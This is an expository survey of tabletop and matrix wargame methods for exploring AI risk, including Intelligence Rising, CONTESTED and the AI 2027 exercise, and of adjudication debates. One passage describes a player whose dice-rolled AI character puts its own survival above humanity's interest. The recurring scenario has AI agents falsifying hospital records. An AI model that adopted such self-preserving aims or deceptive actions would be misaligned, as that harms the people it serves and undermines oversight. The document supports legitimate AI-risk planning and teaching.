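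The 83% depends heavily on the facilitator. If the facilitator had counted the public health specialist's objection, the chance would have been 72%. The worked example in *Kazhdyy Gorod* includes a similar judgement. A police chief gives four reasons why his officers can disperse a protest, and the other players give two objections. The facilitator finds one unconvincing and the other weak, and counts the two as a single objection, which gives the chief a 92% chance instead of 83%.

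These figures come from counting arguments, and every strong argument has the same weight whatever it is about. A persuasive group could easily produce 92% for an action that would never work, so the figures should not be read as forecasts. Mouat says this method is most common in recreational games, and that professional games usually use estimative probability.

### The same action by estimative probability

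In this method, participants hear the arguments and each privately estimates the chance of success. They reveal their estimates at the same time, so nobody can copy a colleague. Mouat wants everyone present to take part, including people who are not playing a role.

An emergency planner who has been watching the laboratory game also gives an estimate, making five in total. The power specialist, who still expects someone to keep a link open, gives 30%. The public health specialist gives 40%, the communication specialist and the planner both give 60%, and the cyber specialist, who proposed the action, gives 90%. The median, or middle value, is 60%, so the action succeeds if the percentage dice roll is 60 or less.

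The mean would be 56%. Mouat prefers the median or the most common estimate, mainly because they are quicker to find. The median also limits the influence of one very confident person. If the cyber specialist had written 100%, the median would still be 60%. But it equally limits the influence of a specialist who is the only one in the group to know the answer.

The notetaker records all five estimates, because the spread is at least as informative as the median. If all five people had written 60%, the odds would have been the same, but there would have been no disagreement to explain. Here the facilitator can ask the people with the highest and lowest estimates for their reasons. The power specialist is thinking about how staff behave and the cyber specialist about how the system works, which suggests that someone should check whether emergency departments stay connected when ordered to disconnect.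 The organisers can ask a hospital the next day.

Mouat warns that competitive players may vote for their own success, and suggests the facilitator may have to stop them from voting on their own actions. In this example, that rule would remove the 90% and lower the median to 50%. Organisers should choose the rule before the game begins, when nobody knows whom it will help.

Words for probability are also ambiguous. Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of teaching slides, observes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. If the power specialist says that success is "unlikely", the cyber specialist may take that to mean 10% or 40%. Asking for numbers is safer, and always for the chance of success, since people react differently to a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure.

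#### Why ask everyone?

The case for estimative probability rests on research into the wisdom of crowds, where groups often estimate better than individuals. Mouat, following a popular book by James Surowiecki, writes that this requires members who have different information, form their opinions independently and draw on local knowledge, as well as a way to combine their judgements. Making estimates privately helps keep them independent, and taking the median combines them.

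The fit is imperfect, partly because players write their estimates right after hearing the same arguments, so a fluent speaker can move all five at once. Mouat tries to limit this by keeping the debate short. Five is also a very small crowd, and if all five share a false belief about what AI agents can do, the median will reflect it.

For this reason, Mouat allows a panel of experts to rule on technical questions, such as whether a type of cyberattack is possible, as long as they explain their ruling. He would not use a panel to predict how people respond to each other in a conflict, because he thinks the research favours role-play for that. The cyber specialist's action involves both kinds of question. A software expert could say whether the agents are confined to the records system, but has no special insight into whether a tired nurse will unplug a terminal.

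Some participants object to using dice, usually because they associate them with children's games. Mouat reports that special forces and senior commanders, who are used to risk, tend not to mind, and he recommends asking them to roll first. If someone senior still refuses, the group can vote with cards marked "agree", "disagree" and "not sure", and a majority decides. When the majority is narrow, many unsure votes suggest that the action would have little effect, while few suggest that it would divide people and might provoke a backlash.

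### Government use, and a gap on AI

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, often uses matrix games. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) recommends them for teaching, because players quickly see where their choices lead. It also recommends them for early analysis, when analysts are still working out which factors matter and how they are related. They can then study those factors with other methods or in a more structured game.

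Dstl also supported the design of the Matrix Game Construction Kit, which Rex Brynen, Tom Mouat and Tom Fisher published in 2017. According to The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Matrix Game Construction Kit*, the box contains core rules, two complete games, and 255 blank tokens with more than 700 stickers for designing new games. One game is about the Islamic State insurgency in Iraq and the other is about plotting a coup in a fictional dictatorship. The kit is a cheap way to start. A designer could use it for the laboratory scenario by making tokens for hospitals, the control room and the false alert, but would still have to supply all the knowledge about AI.

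Neither Dstl nor any other government body appears to have published a matrix game on AI risk as of October 2026. Published government work that uses the format covers other subjects. *Matrix Game Methodology* (Zegers, 2011), for example, describes a Canadian defence research project that supported marine security planning for the 2010 Winter Olympics. Mouat mentions a matrix game on a cyber awareness course at the UK Defence Academy, which is closer to AI. An experiment in *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses AI in a matrix-style exercise, but as the adjudicator.

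The case for using matrix games on AI risk is therefore an argument by analogy. If the format helps police, soldiers and diplomats think about a crisis that none of them fully understands, it may also help a hospital and a power company. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is thin even on the format's usual subjects. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* lists the shortage of academic research as one of the threats to the format. Gledhill, Zhu and Zwarts are among the few academics to study play directly, and in *Polimatrix* they analyse how players talk during a game.

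### What Dstl thinks goes wrong

Mike Bagwell and Rikki Parsons of Dstl, which knows matrix games well, gave a talk on the format's limitations at the Connections UK (2023) conference for professional wargamers. In their slides, they criticise matrix games mainly as a tool for analysis, where a sponsor wants to learn something reliable about the world.

Their first complaint is about "unknown unknowns". In a game where anything can happen, players and adjudicators have little data to guide them and can't tell what they are missing, so the whole game can proceed from a false assumption. The rule that unchallenged actions succeed makes this worse. Suppose the public health specialist telephones the laboratory, and nobody at the table knows that the staff there read their results from the same corrupted records. Nobody objects, so the call succeeds automatically, and "the outbreak is false"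 becomes a fact that players will cite for the rest of the game. In a seminar game, the same mistake would be one remark among many. For an organiser who can't fill every specialist seat, this is probably a bigger concern than the dice.

Dstl also finds that play drifts towards whatever the players know best. A matrix game can in theory include any factor, but a group of three cybersecurity specialists and one doctor will mostly argue about computers. One remedy comes from a 1994 game about the Spanish Civil War, described on Wargaming Miscellany, in which each player had to submit one political and one military argument every turn. A designer could similarly ask the laboratory players for one action in their own field and one that affects somebody else's.

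Another problem is that a matrix game usually treats all actors alike and gives them equal turns, which in Dstl's view understates some roles and inflates others. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* counts the same feature as an advantage, because every agency can take part equally. Equal turns are useful for hearing from the power operator, who might otherwise say little, but they are bad for estimating what would happen, because a regional power operator and a national government do not have equal influence on events. AI agents make the distortion larger, since thousands of them could act in the time the hospitals need to hold one meeting. A designer can let one action cover all the agents, but somebody then has to decide how much they could achieve in a turn.

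The results are also hard to repeat. Adjudicators rule quickly, and Dstl has seen them judge similar actions differently between games and even within one game. Their own knowledge and outlook can bias these rulings. If nobody records the reasons, analysts can't tell afterwards why an event happened or whether a different assumption would have changed it. Dstl doubts that asking every participant to estimate the likelihood of success solves this, because estimative probability cards may reinforce groupthink. Mouat sees the same cards as the best way to protect independent judgement. The cards do prevent people from copying each other's estimates, but they can't correct a belief that everyone already shared.

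Finally, matrix games can be unpleasant for some players. Their colleagues judge their ideas in public, and people who speak clearly and argue with confidence have an advantage. Dstl says that the most senior or most expert person often dominates and crowds out other views. People who are new to gaming or come from a different background may find this daunting, and an exercise that mixes hospital staff with security officials will include several such people. Participants working in a second language are at a further disadvantage. Mouat advises that the most senior people should vote last in a show of hands, and secret estimates also help. Neither measure helps a player who never voices the argument, so a facilitator might ask for written reasons before anyone speaks.

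Dstl notes that well-designed matrix games can address many of these faults, and that its criticisms describe the games as the presenters had most often seen them run. The slides draw on the presenters' experience and do not count how often each fault occurs. The presenters were also introducing their own alternative, but Dstl still uses matrix games, so it has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

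### CONTESTED: the arguments move to before the game

In 2021 Dstl began looking for a strategic game that was easier to repeat and compare than a matrix game but kept some of its flexibility and speed. It also wanted officials to be able to play without gaming experts in the room, including during a crisis. The result was CONTESTED, which Dstl describes as "essentially a Matrix Game with rigid adjudication".

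Players receive an extensive list of actions, meant to make them consider options outside their own expertise. They have personal objectives and different starting conditions, so the actors are no longer equal by default. The designers wrote a booklet that gives the possible effects and chances of success for each action. Subject experts and other reviewers examined these outcomes beforehand, and the designers tested them in repeated play. The adjudicator looks up the result and reads out a short description, which a more experienced adjudicator can expand into a fuller story. Players submit their orders on simple forms, which also give analysts a record of what each player tried to do.

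This addresses several of Dstl's own complaints. The same action has the same odds every time, no matter who proposes it or how well they speak. An outside reader can also ask Dstl to change a number in the booklet, but can't challenge a quick ruling that an adjudicator kept no record of.

Prewritten outcomes do not seem to force every group into the same story. *Wargaming Insights from UK PONI-Dstl Event for Early Career Professionals*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three teams playing a nuclear version of CONTESTED from the same starting position. The games and their outcomes differed, which RUSI attributes to the players' diversity of thought. That may be right, but chance could also explain the differences, and three games are too few to tell. RUSI's *Introduction to Nuclear Deterrence Wargaming* (2026) announced another nuclear event with CONTESTED, so the game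 was still in use five years after Dstl began the work.

CONTESTED removes most of the arguing. In the laboratory example, the power specialist mentioned the open links only because the rules required players to give reasons why the action might fail. Players don't have to give those reasons if the odds are already in a booklet. The designers and reviewers argued about the odds among themselves months earlier, and the result depends on whether they invited somebody who knows how control rooms work. Unknown unknowns remain, but finding them is now up to the designers, who at least have time to look. With AI, they would also have to keep looking, because the booklet would go out of date as quickly as a script.

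Players also lose some freedom to surprise the designers when they must choose from a list of actions. A list for a war in the Sudan would probably not include a vote on Irish Home Rule. But in *Save Gordon!*, an early matrix game set there, one of the Mahdist players argued that the defeat of a Home Rule Bill had brought down the government in London, and that the new government had ordered British forces to leave. The umpire took the argument seriously because it was historically possible. The British players defeated it, but doing so used up their arguments for the turn, so they could not advance.

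A designer can add such an idea to the list for the next group, because CONTESTED is easy to modify. But the first group to think of it needs an adjudicator to rule on it immediately, and Dstl designed CONTESTED to avoid that kind of ruling.

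## Free play: teams choose their own course

In free play, each team decides what to attempt, a control team works out what happens, and the teams continue from that outcome. Most of the organisers' work is ruling on unexpected actions.

### How a turn works

Free play needs at least two teams with different goals. The four specialists in the laboratory scenario disagreed about what to do first, but they all wanted the region to get through the day safely. With no other players, they could have settled their differences by talking, and a seminar game would have worked as well.

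The best-documented free-play game about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe the phases of a turn in its early form:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses its actions, some in private and some in public.
3. The facilitator determines the results, sometimes with the help of a random number.
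4. The facilitator tells some results only to the team concerned and announces the rest in a "world update" at the start of the next turn.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement in the later game, where every team commits to its actions before it learns what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together. Two teams can each make a reasonable move and find that the moves undermine each other. In a matrix game, the second player already knows whether the first player's action succeeded.

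Secret moves can also take several turns to have a visible effect. If one company steals another's research in the second turn and keeps quiet, the victim may spend three more turns planning around a lead it no longer has. The control team therefore has to track what is true in the game separately from what each team knows.

After the last turn, the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden. Avin and colleagues also ask players how well their role met its goal, which developments surprised them, and which results they think the facilitator got wrong.

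The main argument for role-play is that people are bad at predicting a conflict by thinking about it on their own. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices forecast poorly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately. The researchers could check those forecasts against known outcomes, but nobody can yet check a forecast about governments competing over AGI. The research is therefore a good reason to use role-play to think through a conflict, but it gives much weaker support for treating the outcome of a particular AI game as a prediction.

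### What players are free to change

In free play, teams are free mainly to choose their actions. Organisers have to decide separately how much freedom players get over rules, goals and time.

A team may be free to propose any treaty but have only two actions a turn. Its goal may come from a briefing sheet, or the players may choose their own. The game's timing includes how long a turn lasts, how many months it represents and how quickly the technology improves. If the technology improves at the same speed whatever the players do, the game can't show whether any of their decisions would have slowed it down.

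Free play requires more than assigning roles, because some of the bad news a team receives should result from another team's actions. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day exercise in which participants represented governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It spanned more domains than most AI games, with a possible biological attack, cyberattacks and rising international tension. But the organisers supplied the escalating threats through simulated press releases and intelligence reports, so participants mainly responded to events, as in a seminar game.

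### Intelligence Rising before it had rules

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried a role-play about AI strategy in July 2017, and development of Intelligence Rising began in 2018. Until mid-2019 the game had no fixed structure. Players chose their own roles, and only time and their creativity limited what they could do. By early 2020, the designers had run more than 30 events for groups of three to 70 people.

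The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious. Their rule of thumb was that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. This helps because if every player always chose the most likely action, the game would produce a future without surprises, which is very unlikely.

In one of these free-form games, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. China was about to send the first 10,000 citizens to a small city on Mars. Newspaper sources confirmed that somebody had developed AGI, and were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

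No designer had written this future beforehand. But the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had, so the 17.1% depends on one person's view of how the world works.

#### Why the designers added structure

Avin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the facilitator's "world model", which they tried to improve by keeping up with AI research. They also found it hard to identify patterns because the free-form games explored so many different scenarios. A game about job losses, for example, is hard to compare with one about espionage.

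In late summer 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and produced the first complete structured version of the game. It has four teams, two representing states and two representing multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team takes two policy actions that it invents and decides how to allocate its AI research. A "technology tree" shows which technologies a team must develop before it can attempt others. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each organisation has a limited amount of AI talent, and players roll one die for each unit they assign to a project. The later game also tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Actions can change these values, which help determine results.

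The game sensibly uses rules to decide how quickly research projects succeed and leaves players free to choose policy. Players are unlikely to know better than the facilitator how quickly a project would succeed, but they may well think of a better treaty.

The tree has a disadvantage too, because every group inherits the designers' view of AI progress. The designers deliberately made progress faster than they expected, partly so that players would take rapid change seriously and partly so that world politics would still be familiar when advanced AI arrived. By 2024 this faster version had proved more accurate than their estimates. They deserve some credit for that, but they had not intended the tree's speed as a forecast.

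Players improvised despite the structure. Some founded new organisations or proposed products that were not in the game. Others found the growing number of research options overwhelming and chose at random, took the first that seemed good enough, or aimed for a single distant technology.

### What facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected the lessons that three senior facilitators drew from 43 games. The games ran between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play.

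One of the most common events was a team secretly stealing a rival's algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The victims often learned only near the end that their earlier success might count for nothing because they had not secured their systems. In a seminar game, someone could briefly mention this risk and everyone would agree that it was important. A team in free play has actually neglected its security, so the facilitator can ask why that seemed reasonable several turns earlier.

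In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes only from the middle of the game, but a good outcome almost always required rivals to coordinate as well. Games also often went better when teams paused development before AGI to check that their systems were safe, although the facilitators admit that pausing may be less realistic. Even games with strong safety work could end badly when a state that was falling behind started a conflict to stop a rival from imposing its values on the world. The facilitators came to believe that agreements protecting each government's autonomy were critical.

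The designers set up the game as a race, so the race itself should not be counted as a finding. What happened to agreements during the race is more informative, but this evidence may be circular because the facilitators decided what a treaty or a pause achieved. If they already believed that cooperation was necessary, their rulings could have helped cooperative teams succeed.

The players' knowledge of their roles also affected the results. Most came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The facilitators observed that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. That portrayal shows how mostly Western players imagine China and is weak evidence about what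 the Chinese government would do.

#### How much the recollections can support

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. The study analyses what three facilitators remembered and concluded in structured interviews with a specialist. All three also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and they were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Uneventful games are easy to forget, so thefts and late wars may be more prominent in their memories than they were in play. A tally kept during the games would have helped to check this.

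The game is also mainly for teaching. Of the 43 games, 16 were for university courses, student groups or other academic groups, four were for AI companies and two were for insurers. The list includes no identified government department, hospital or power company, though it records three clients only as "other". The facilitators believe playing could greatly change people's beliefs about AI, but they describe this as an impression from talking to players. They said a separate study with surveys and interviews was under way.

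Intelligence Rising provides good evidence that free play about AI is practical and that groups repeatedly run into certain problems, such as theft and broken agreements. It provides much weaker evidence about how often those problems would arise outside the game.

### Tsunami and the AI Futures exercise

RAND designed Tsunami to explore how developing and deploying AGI might change relations between states. It focuses on national leaders, who must bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

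RAND's October 2025 paper draws lessons about how nations might behave and, more broadly, about how to design games on policy questions such as AGI. Designers of other free-play games should treat both as part of the result, because it is easy to mistake the effect of a rule for a finding about nations. For example, if a game makes military threats easy and negotiation slow, the players acting as national leaders will probably threaten each other often.

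The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on its scenario AI 2027, in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is the AI researcher Steven Adler's first-hand account of taking part. About a dozen people each played a character with influence over AI, such as the US president, and one player represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months.

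Adler played the AI. He had to roll dice to determine its values before making any plans, and the result was an AI that would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. Dice in a matrix game usually decide whether an action succeeds, but here they decided what one of the players wanted, so neither Adler nor the organisers could choose to make the AI a villain.

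A facilitator from the project guided the players through the consequences of their choices. In this kind of game, the facilitator has to make many quick judgements about what an action achieves. The AI's abilities were less open to argument because the designers had them grow at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast. The players had a great deal of freedom in how they responded to that progress.

The starting point has since changed. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from a Montreal AI safety community, describes a game that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players then move forward month by month. The roles include the company's leadership and its safety team, so conflict can arise within an organisation as well as between organisations.

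| Game | What players choose | What the designers set | How actions get results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Intelligence Rising | Usually their roles, and any action | Four to eight turns of one or two years each | The facilitator's judgement, sometimes with a random number |
| Structured Intelligence Rising | Two policy actions a turn and the direction of their research | The teams and the technology tree | The facilitator resolves all teams' actions together, using the tracked resources |
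| AI Futures exercise | Their character's actions | The roles and the pace of AI progress, with dice for the AI's values | A facilitator guides the consequences |

### The laboratory scenario with an opponent

In a free-play version of the laboratory scenario, an opposing team plays the group that controls the AI agents. The team's goal is to make the public lose confidence in the regional government, and its briefing doesn't specify a method. The four specialists form the regional team and sit in a separate room. The control team has a facilitator, a notetaker and a hospital IT manager, who is included because the designers expect the two sides to fight over the records system.

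The first turn goes as expected. The opposing team has its agents alter more test results, while the regional team decides to take the system offline. The control team rules that the disruption stops and that hospitals start working on paper.

In the second turn, the opposing team loses interest in the records. It sees from the public news that people are still talking about the outbreak, so it decides to spread a claim that officials are hiding the truth. Meanwhile, the regional team has called the laboratory and confirmed that the alert is false. It decides to announce this and to say that the records system is offline as a precaution.

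Neither team knows what the other has chosen. The control team reads both decisions and sees that the official denial will arrive just as people are hearing that officials are lying. The denial is true and could have ended the alarm, but now it seems to confirm the rumour, and the missing records look like part of the cover-up.

The control team now has to answer questions it did not prepare for:

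- How many people believe the claim, and do they stay at home or go to a hospital?
- Can hospitals that are working on paper cope with a crowd of worried visitors?
- How many control-room staff will miss the afternoon shift?
- How few people can run the region's power supply safely?

The IT manager can help with the second question, but nobody on the control team has worked in a power control room or studied how rumours spread. The power specialist would know the minimum staffing but is in the other room, and asking would reveal that staffing will soon be a problem. In a matrix game, the power specialist would hear the proposed action and could argue about it. Free play keeps moves secret, so the control team can't consult the players who know most about the subject.

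Free play also requires the facilitator to invent people who were not in the plan, such as a local reporter, a union representative and the manager of a neighbouring power company. The facilitator might decide that a quarter of the afternoon shift stays at home. That figure is a guess, but both teams will have to plan around it for the rest of the game.

Finally, the control team decides what the regional team would notice, and tells it that hospital waiting rooms are filling up and several control-room staff have called in sick. The regional team doesn't know about the rumour yet, so it may wonder whether the laboratory was wrong and the outbreak is real. The specialists must then decide whether to repeat a denial they no longer fully believe. The designers had not written this route from a false medical alert to a possible power failure, and the attackers did not need to touch the power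 network.

### Keeping the costs under control

Free play needs many more rulings than the other formats. Four teams with two policy actions each would produce 48 actions in a six-turn game, and the facilitator has to consider how the actions in each turn affect one another. The limit of two policy actions keeps this manageable, and the technology tree settles in advance a question that would otherwise come up every turn. Organisers can also automate the rulings. In a game by Contrary Research, five teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master processes them all at once and narrates what happens. This saves the facilitator time, but organisers still have to consider whether the rulings are good.

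The rulings and negotiations also take time. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form, and Gruetzemacher said that attempts at a shorter version had not worked. RAND's seminar games take only two hours. Online games are easier to attend, but Gruetzemacher found that online players tended to drift off or answer emails.

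Coverage of the domains is uneven because the teams decide where the story goes. After the first turn of the laboratory game, the cyber specialist has little to do. In Intelligence Rising, cybersecurity and supply chain disruptions often come up, but the game is too broad to examine them in detail. Players also steer towards what they know. Those with a technical background often concentrate on research breakthroughs, and those from policy or business on governance and markets.

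It is better to prepare the control team for more than one domain than to force the opposing team back to the records system, much as the US military restricted its opposing force in the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise. Forcing the team back would remove the reason for choosing free play. Before the game, the designers can ask every specialist a few general questions, such as how few people can run a control room, and keep the answers in a folder. They can also put a second power specialist on the control team. Intelligence Rising uses shock events to represent important actors that no team plays, such as start-ups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommend narrower games about specific risks, and suggest developing them from short decision games in which players respond to a prompt and explain their choices.

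Results are hard to compare even when the teams and rules stay the same, because after two or three turns each group faces a different situation. Fixed roles and a fixed technology tree help, and so would a written reason for every important ruling. Analysts can most fairly compare the first turn, when every group still has the same information. In later turns, they can look for problems that recur in different circumstances, as the Intelligence Rising facilitators did with theft, but they should be wary of expressing those as percentages.

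Players may also choose implausible actions in order to win. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for Intelligence Rising players, asks them to act as their characters might. Even so, a player who badly wants to win may take a risk that no real president would accept. Designers can discourage this by setting conditions, such as a global catastrophe, under which every team loses.

A team that knows it is playing the last turn faces a similar temptation, because it has no reason to fear retaliation. Organisers can avoid this by not announcing which turn will be the last. If the opposing team in the laboratory game suddenly becomes reckless, the facilitator can also ask the players why the real group would risk getting caught. If their only answer is that the session is about to end, analysts should leave that move out of their findings.

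## Who decides whether an action works

In the free-play version of the laboratory scenario, a false medical alert nearly caused a power failure after the facilitator, during a busy turn, guessed that a quarter of the control-room shift would stay at home. If the facilitator had guessed one in twenty, the power specialist could probably have covered the gap and the scenario would have developed differently. The outcome depended on the facilitator's guess as well as the players' choices.

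### From rule tables to umpires

Prussian officers faced the same problem. In the early 1820s Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, an army lieutenant, invented a new type of Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). An umpire used tables and dice to work out, for example, what a cannon did to a line of infantry. According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), Karl von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, saw a demonstration in 1824 and called it a school for war. Within weeks he obtained a royal order for every regiment to buy the game and play it regularly in winter.

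*Adjudication* (2020), a set of notes for a wargaming course in Australia, gives the simple example of a rule that an attacker with three times the defender's strength wins. Later rulebooks added exceptions for all kinds of circumstances and rules for supply. Many players began to exploit the rulebook to win and lost interest in the military problem, according to *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*.

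In 1876 Colonel Julius von Verdy du Vernois published a book that, according to the Hoover Institution, called for umpires to decide results from their own expertise, without the charts and tables. By then, armies abroad had taken up wargaming because they thought it had helped Prussia win its wars of 1866 and 1870. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, writes that methods based on the game director's judgement became more popular as the games spread. Wargamers still use both rules and judgement.

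### Rigid, semi-rigid and free

The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* compares rigid adjudication to chess, where strict rules determine what each move does. It compares free adjudication to judging an art show, where the judge relies only on professional discernment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the lead adjudicator may even overrule the rules. Rigid rules reduce the adjudicator's bias but limit flexibility. The college often uses free adjudication because its games about strategy depend on expert judgement.

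Suppose the communication specialist in the laboratory scenario tells control-room staff at 11:00 that the outbreak alert is false, more than an hour after they first read it. Under rigid adjudication, the control team looks up a late denial in its table and finds that 25% of the shift stays at home. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts from the same 25%, lowers it to 15% because the message came from the staff's own supervisor, and writes down why. Under free adjudication, the adjudicator has no table, considers how tired and worried the staff are, and decides that a third of the shift stays at home.

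The 25% is a designer's guess from some months earlier, although it looks more objective than the other two figures. The course notes in *Adjudication* make this point about the strength ratings of military units in board wargames. Fixed numbers still require good judgement, but from the designer instead of the adjudicator. With a table, reviewers can at least check the numbers before the game, and the same numbers apply to every team.

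Whichever method the adjudicator uses, the players may or may not take part in the ruling. In closed adjudication, the control team decides without them. In open adjudication, the opposing sides settle the result together in something like a facilitated discussion. (Some writers use "open" differently, to mean free adjudication.) Open adjudication would let the power specialist object that a third is absurd, but it would also reveal moves that the other team wanted to keep secret.

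| Format | Usual method of adjudication | Do players help to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted exercise | Little or none during play, because the designers have already written what happens next | No |
| Seminar game | Free, if anyone rules on results at all | Often, through discussion |
| Matrix game | Between semi-rigid and free | Yes |
| Free play | Rigid, semi-rigid or free | Usually not, because teams keep moves secret |

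Seminar games vary the most in who decides whether an action works. In RAND's Day After games, the second turn is written in advance, so nobody has to rule on what the first recommendation achieved. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes another kind, in which referees use their expertise to judge each proposal and tell the players how the situation has changed. The group can also go back to an earlier moment and try a different proposal.

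Matrix games are hard to classify because a rule turns the arguments into odds, but the facilitator decides which arguments count. The course notes add a fourth category, consensus, for them because the players accept the odds before anyone rolls. Estimative probability fits this category better than the two-dice method because it has the whole group set the odds. CONTESTED, a Dstl game that takes its results from a prewritten booklet, is rigid.

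The "free" in free play refers to what the players may attempt, not to the adjudicator's freedom. Most games mix adjudication methods. Intelligence Rising, for example, uses dice for research projects and relies much more on the facilitator's judgement for treaties. This makes sense when some questions have better data than others. In the laboratory scenario, an adjudicator could use a fixed rule for how many people it takes to run the control room, because the power operator knows the number, and use judgement for how many people believe a rumour.

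### The adjudicator as the dominant player

The Naval War College's handbook defines the adjudicator as an impartial judge. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor there, argues in *Adjudication* (2011) that this is a mistake for the kinds of problem people most want to explore. He starts from ordinary battles, for which physics and the records of many small engagements show what could happen when two forces meet, and the adjudicator can roll dice to choose among those possibilities. No such records exist for an information campaign during a regional nuclear war, because nobody has fought such a war.

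The adjudicator therefore ends up deciding all of these:

- what could happen as a result of the players' moves
- which of those things did happen
- what each team learns about it

The last two are especially powerful. Adjudicators in exploratory games often choose a result that will make the players deal with a problem the sponsor cares about, rather than the most likely result. To do this, they have to predict how the players will react. The adjudicator is therefore forecasting a situation that the organisers set up the game to understand, while knowing as little about it as the players do. Downes-Martin concludes that adjudicators and their advisers are themselves players, and the dominant ones. He adds that if the advisers did know more than the players, the organisers should have asked them to play.

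A Cold War nuclear game shows how much one ruling can matter. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of such games and found that the senior American officials who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had written a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency, but never had the chance to decide whether to give it. The players said afterwards that they might not have used the weapons if they'd had more time to discuss it. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that a participant who heard Pauly describe this game thought the control team should have asked the players whether they wanted the order to go ahead. A reader who saw only the result would count this as a game in which players chose nuclear war.

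Downes-Martin also argues that experts won't notice the problem. He cites a psychology experiment in which the least competent people greatly overestimated their competence, and adds that older, experienced people tend to be overconfident about events they can't control. By definition, nobody is skilled at a truly new problem. His evidence on experienced people is weaker, since it comes from a book about military failures and a magazine article by Malcolm Gladwell. But the structural part of his argument doesn't depend on the psychology, because even a modest and careful adjudicator would have to decide how many people believe the rumour.

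The published version, *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin 2013), limits the argument to games that explore new situations and excludes those that teach officers about well-understood ones. A teacher who knows how a flood develops can reasonably steer a class towards the lesson, but the facilitator of an AI exercise may believe just as firmly in a lesson that nobody has established. How far the argument applies also depends on the format, because a control team that rules in secret has more power than one that asks everybody for an estimate. In a seminar game with prewritten events, whoever wrote the events holds most of that power.

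#### Reasons matter more than decisions

Downes-Martin also objects to analysts treating players' decisions as the main result. He cites research finding that people can't reliably predict what they would do if they had different information. Players who imagine themselves in a future crisis are making this sort of prediction, so their choices are a poor guide to what officials would do in a real one.

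This claim may be too strong. The designers of Intelligence Rising cite role-play research suggesting that acting out a conflict improves predictions, though nobody can yet check whether this holds for an AI crisis.

Downes-Martin argues that analysts should study beliefs, because people hold on to them even when the evidence changes. He wants analysts to ask why players made or rejected a decision, what message they meant to send by it and what message the other side received. The Naval War College ran a nuclear game along these lines in 2009. Its analysts compared the effects each team intended with what its opponent did in the next move. They did not analyse the adjudicators in the same way, though Downes-Martin thinks they could easily have collected the same information from them.

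If people don't know what motivates them, their explanations will be unreliable too. Downes-Martin accepts this and warns against taking players' statements about their beliefs at face value, so he prefers to compare what they expected with what they got. This is sensible, but he presents the idea that beliefs seen in a game predict behaviour outside it as a hypothesis, and one game does not test it.

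Others at the college share part of Downes-Martin's view. At a forum that Burns and colleagues reported on, Pete Pellegrino said it is a mistake to focus on the adjudicated output rather than the players' decisions. Downes-Martin would go further and study the reasoning behind those decisions. Both agree that "the region lost power" is not a finding merely because it happened in the game.

### When nobody knows the true odds

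AI exercises raise many questions that no rules or tables cover. The forum's participants found it hard to adjudicate how information operations affect public opinion, largely for this reason. The laboratory scenario needs a ruling on that effect and also on what AI agents would do next. There is even less experience to draw on for the second ruling.

An organiser can still rule on whether an action works, as long as the ruling is only meant to give the players a new decision to make. Any plausible result will do that. If the organiser rules that a quarter of the shift stays at home, the power specialist has to choose between asking a neighbouring company for staff and cutting supply somewhere. How the specialist chooses may be informative even if the real figure would have been 5%.

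When nobody in the room can say how many staff would stay away, it often helps to ask how many absences the control room could tolerate, which the power specialist can probably answer. The facilitator can ask for that number after the turn, and then ask what the group would do just below it and just above it. The operator can check an answer such as "We can cope until four people are missing" the next day, and it doesn't depend on the facilitator's guess.

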